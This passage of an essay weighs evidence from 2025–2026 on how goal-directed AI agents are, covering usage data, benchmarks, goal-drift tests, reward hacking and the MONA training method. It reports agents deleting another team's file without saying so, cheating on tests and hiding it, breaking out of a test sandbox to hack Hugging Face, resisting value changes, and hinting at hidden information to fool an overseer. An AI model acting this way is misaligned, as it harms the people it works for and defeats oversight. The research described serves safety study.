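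By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. This resembles the move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" that Sotala described in the military, except that individual programmers made it without pressure to act faster than an enemy. The higher rate of interruptions is a sign of active supervision, but it may also reflect harder tasks, and it doesn't measure how closely users watched the turns they didn't interrupt.

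Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. This shows that a company can sell an otherwise ordinary agent with some of the behaviour Shah hoped for. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

Other companies build their own agents on Claude through a public programming interface. In a sample of nearly a million actions from this traffic, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower than 73%. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests this may be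 partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which is close to Gwern's point about speed.

A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Claude took about ten actions per instruction, and about 16 when it did most of the planning.

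This division of labour fits both Drexler's expectation that people will keep strategic decisions for themselves and Shah's reply to the economic argument. But an agent that makes 80% of the decisions about means does much of what Shah's definition requires. The averages probably also overstate human control, because Anthropic left out sessions that run without a user present. It describes these sessions as a substantial share of activity, and people are likely to decide least in them.

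At Google, too, AI did much of the work while people mostly directed it. AI generated 25% of the company's new code in October 2024 and 75% by 2026, and human developers reviewed it, The Decoder reported in *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. But in October 2026, about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the company's safety report on its model *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

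Agents still fail at many complete jobs, though much less often than they did, which is one reason to keep a person involved. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025), which introduced a benchmark of the same name in October 2025, gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design and animation. People then judged whether a client would find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the record was 16.1%, as the Chinese technology site DoNews reported in *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026). In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, a result that Anthropic published with its announcement of *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

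At a success rate of 41.3%, more than half of deliveries would disappoint a client who accepted them unchecked, so checking is still clearly worthwhile. When the rate was 2.5%, it hardly made sense to delegate at all. If the rate keeps rising, the break-even rule predicts that clients will start to skip checks on the cheapest projects. However, the index measures finished work, which an agent could produce by following a familiar routine, so it doesn't show how persistently agents pursue a goal when they meet unexpected obstacles.

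Workers often want something short of full automation. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. The workers favoured automation for 46% of the tasks, often because it would free time for more valuable work. The most common preference across occupations was an equal partnership with the agent. Workers therefore want systems that can act, but far less often want systems that take over their work. But employers usually decide which software to buy, and they may value a worker's continued involvement less than the worker does.

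In medicine, one regulator controlled how quickly an AI system could act with less human review. Stein's study of public tools, which ended in February 2026, found medical tools that processed images but none that authorised prescriptions. On 5 October 2026, a pilot approved by Utah began letting Nolla Health's AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

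Under these terms, physicians withdraw first from decisions where a mistake would do little harm, and only after they have had a chance to see how often mistakes happen. By the end of the process, the system acts on its own, but its task is as narrow as it was at the start. A service could treat thousands of patients this way without planning beyond the next prescription.

### Usefulness or rivalry

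The growth in use doesn't show why people adopted agents. A firm that buys Codex because it saves time and a firm that buys it for fear of falling behind look the same in OpenAI's records. Separating the two motives would require something like a comparison of firms with and without close competitors, and none of these usage studies makes one. OpenAI and Anthropic also have data only on their own customers, and both have a commercial interest in reporting that customers trust their products with more work.

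Companies mostly say they build or use agents because agents are useful. Google DeepMind argues that scientists face a growing "burden of knowledge" and that questions in fields such as drug discovery have become too complex for human teams to tackle quickly. Google has said that agents and developers working together completed a complicated code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. These reasons are sensible and would hold even for a company with no rivals, but a company would also give them to sell agents, whatever its private motives.

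Some employers' behaviour hints at competitive pressure. Meta aimed to have agents assist with 55% of code changes in certain engineering groups by the end of 2025, according to internal documents that TechSpot described in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. By setting a target, Meta went beyond letting engineers adopt agents on their own, perhaps because it was confident of the gains or worried that other companies would get them first. TechSpot also reports that some teams at Google DeepMind are allowed to use Anthropic's Claude Code alongside Google's own models, which has reportedly caused friction among employees. The decision suggests that Claude Code was useful enough to outweigh the embarrassment of relying on a competitor's agent, though the need to keep up with that competitor could make it more useful still.

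Safety decisions are a better place to look for competitive pressure, because in them a company may give up something it says it values. Anthropic at first judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release. On 9 June 2026 it released a model of the same class, called Fable, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic said that strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allow Fable to serve all users, and it repeated this when it announced the November versions. If the safeguards work, they are reason enough to release the model, but competition may still have affected the timing.

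A clearer sign came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The decision later featured in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, which The Next Web covered in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). A unilateral commitment binds one developer whatever the others do, so it puts that developer at the greatest disadvantage when rivals are close behind. Dropping it is what we would expect if Wei Dai's worry about competition is right, and it counts against Shah's hope that developers who understood the risks would accept a less competitive position. But a pledge to pause concerns how fast a company develops powerful AI, whether or not that AI is an agent, so Anthropic could have dropped it to build a better chatbot.

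## How goal-directed today's agents prove in tests

Under Shah's definition, whether a system is goal-directed depends on what it does when its circumstances change. Usage logs rarely show this, but researchers can test it by giving an agent a goal in a controlled setting and then moving the obstacles, adding distractions or changing the goal.

### Reinforcement learning since 2019

Today's commercial agents learn in two stages. A model first learns to predict an enormous body of mostly human writing, a kind of imitation learning. Developers then use RL to reward it for answers that people approve of, as the nonprofit LawZero explains in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). They also reward it for results that a program can check, such as code that passes tests.

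Today's agents can handle tasks that their developers probably didn't train them on, including the simulated trading and text mazes in the experiments below, so Shah's doubt that RL agents did much more than repeat past successes has not held up. Agents also carry over bad habits from training. In August 2026 Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

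He also doubted that anyone could gather enough experience of long tasks to train on. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, tracks the length of tasks that agents can complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that this length is the time a person needs for the task, not the time the agent spends on it. A horizon of 12 hours means the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person 12 hours.

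Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos later reached at least 16, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Sixteen hours is close to the most that METR's tests can measure. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that few of its tasks were still too hard for the newest models, so these figures probably understate what agents could do by December. An online essay called *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow once RL takes up a sizeable share of computing spending.

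METR's tasks come from software and machine-learning work, where results are unusually easy to check. Sixteen hours is also much shorter than the years of running a company that Shah had in mind. Still, agents now complete tasks long enough that his doubt applies to far fewer jobs than it did.

His point about episodes has held up better, since ordinary RL still adds up reward only within an episode, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe in *MONA*. But developers are training with longer episodes, and even short ones would not prevent any goals that come from sources other than reward. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a model trained to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation.

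### How well agents pursue an assigned goal

Shah, by then at Google DeepMind, helped to design one of the more careful measurements. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how hard a model tries from how able it is. They defined goal-directedness as

$$GD = \frac{E[R_{\text{actual}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{full}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

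where R is the score on a task. The three scores come from the model itself, from choosing at random, and from a simulated agent that makes full use of the model's abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 centimetres on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17, and the model manages 16, then its goal-directedness is 0.5. A clumsy model can score 1 if it does its best.

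To estimate those abilities, the team tested each part of the task separately. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading was off by about 10%, so a good estimate required several. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step towards building something than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only a little.

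The ranking of models stayed much the same from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. But these models date from early 2025 or before, and Everitt and colleagues could not test reasoning models properly because those models kept inventing the environment's replies. A model that scores below 1 can still be goal-directed in Shah's sense, because knowing that it is trying to build a tower, even half-heartedly, helps to predict what it will do.

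A later experiment is closer to Shah's noughts-and-crosses example. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through mazes drawn in text. The model did about equally well when they rotated the mazes, mirrored them, or swapped the start with the exit, whereas a program that had only memorised moves for certain layouts would have failed. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the exit in every run.

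Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes, the model collected a key placed on one of them in 67% of runs. So the goal of reaching the exit predicts most of what the model does, but the model also seems to have a habit of going after keys. They also found a rough map of the maze and plans several moves long in the model's internal activity, which is some evidence that it works out a route instead of reacting one square at a time.

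### Keeping to a goal over time

An agent that works for hours also has to keep pursuing its original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The models then received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but never ordered them to switch. The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget that went to stocks that fit the assigned goal. If an agent put 80% into them without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift was 0.2.

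When a plainly worded prompt told the agents to pursue profits, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A prompt that called profit their "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift. Agents had more trouble when they had to follow one aim for a while and then return to another. GPT-4o mini drifted badly after only 16 steps on the temporary aim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 such runs, although it was sometimes slow to sell those it already had.

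The agents seem to drift because they tend to copy what is already in the transcript. When Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier replies with meaningless sentences, the agents drifted more as the number of these replies grew. Equally long filler text in a single message had much less effect. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, but later work supports it.

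In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models barely drifted under pressure alone. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. Some models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones. The results support a weaker version of Shah's old suspicion that agents repeat past behaviour. A modern agent can pursue a goal in unfamiliar circumstances, but a long record of someone pursuing a different goal can make it drift from its own.

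Menon and colleagues also tested whether an assistant would switch goals when its human did, a question Shah and his readers had argued about in 2019. After the agent had spent 15 steps maximising profits, they rewrote its original instructions to ask for lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though Sonnet usually switched when it could reason first. Nobody told the agents that their instructions had changed, so those that kept pursuing profit may have overlooked the change rather than held to their old goal.

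None of these experiments shows that an agent has a goal of its own, because the researchers supplied every goal in a prompt. There are hints that training leaves lasting preferences. Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked best when it appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, qualities that developers train for. They also cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to. That behaviour is much closer to a long-term goal than anything in the trading simulation.

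### Cheating

Agents can also pursue the measured result at the expense of what the user wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to report how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

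| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Market pressure seems to leave developers a good deal of room in how much their agents cheat. OpenAI and Anthropic sell popular agents with the seven lowest cheating rates in the test, so agents probably don't have to cheat to win customers. Customers don't seem to punish cheating reliably either, since a product that cheats in more than half of its runs is still on the market. Rates also vary within a single company, with Google DeepMind's two models differing by a factor of almost eight.

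The spread might not last. Customers had little independent information about cheating before the tracker appeared, and they may now avoid the worst models. The low rates could also partly reflect ability, since an agent that can do a task honestly has less reason to cheat. In that case, cheating would return on harder tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives some reason to expect this. When the institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated without being prompted to, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not admit it afterwards, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Low scores may also be misleading because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and behave accordingly, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

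InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Gaining access to other people's computers is a typical convergent instrumental subgoal, and here it served a goal that would have ended with the test. The incident shows that even a short-term goal can lead agents to do damage, and it fits Shah's more recent expectation that models will learn to grab short-term reward.

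### Rewarding approval instead of outcomes

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is an attempt at a less goal-directed design by Farquhar and colleagues, with Shah as senior author. It changes how RL assigns reward. Instead of the sum of rewards over the rest of the episode, an agent at step i learns to maximise only

$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing how it turns out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer when the agent takes them.

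In the programming experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote the software. It earned reward for valid, correct tests and then for code that passed them. Suppose, for example, that easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point, but the code then earns 1 point against easy tests and 0.6 against thorough ones. Ordinary RL uses the total reward, which is 2 with easy tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA judges the test-writing step only by that step's reward, which is 1 either way, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer easy tests.

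With ordinary RL, the model learned to write trivial tests, and its measured reward rose while its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better code. Both agents tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced it. The experiment used two-step episodes and a model instructed to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, so it is better evidence of the mechanism than of how a commercial agent would perform.

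MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers. It also stops working if approval depends on outcomes. In another experiment, an agent had to summarise loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on them from the summary. When approval was determined by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary.

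An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues think that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach this way. Ordinary RL should therefore keep its lead where the score measures exactly what people want, as in Go, while MONA has a better chance where the score is a poor guide. MONA has one clear commercial advantage over most of the tool-like designs that Gwern criticised, because the overseer does the slow work during training and nobody has to approve each step once the agent is in use.

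MONA's inventors did not recommend it for the systems of January 2025. They thought those systems could do only limited harm and that developers could still notice and correct cheating. The break-in at Hugging Face casts some doubt on that reasoning.

Training an overseer is also hard. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied a small grid game in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the original experiment's data, agents cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary RL. With MONA and a perfect overseer, they never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained one, the best agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Much of this gap may be because Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million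 in the original.

### A predictor without a stake

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes building AI systems around a non-agentic "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and leave any action to separate software. It resembles Karnofsky's tool AI, but Bengio also proposes a way to train it so that it doesn't acquire goals.

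The training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training would reward the system for explaining fixed data and never for what happens after someone uses its answers. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software would use the predictor to estimate how much harm the answer might cause, and withhold it if the risk was too high.

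Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training of this kind is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to understate dangers in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare among possible predictors and that nothing in the training favours them. The proof does not cover ordinary prediction errors, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

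Customers want agents of that last kind, and Barak's argument suggests that they would be easy to build. LawZero, which Bengio founded to develop the Scientist AI, expects the system to oversee other companies' agents as well as help with science. It started in 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In July 2026 it was still proposing experiments to test the proof's assumptions, and the method for labelling the data existed only as a list of requirements. So there is no evidence yet on whether a Scientist AI could predict as well as ordinary models, let alone whether it could compete with agents.

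### What developers ask of their agents

The system that interprets its instructions with common sense is the most commercially advanced of Shah's alternatives. OpenAI now asks for something similar in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, within limits it sets and subject to human oversight, and to treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. An agent that followed this guidance would not delete another team's file to free up space.

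Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

But Shah wanted more than good conduct, and a system whose only goal was to "follow orders sensibly" could satisfy these documents in every ordinary case. The documents also describe what developers want, and Gray Swan's results show that agents can fall well short of what their users want. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training and planned to guide development with a revised version from 2027, so it is not yet clear whether customers will accept an agent that gives up when a rival's agent would find a way around the rules.
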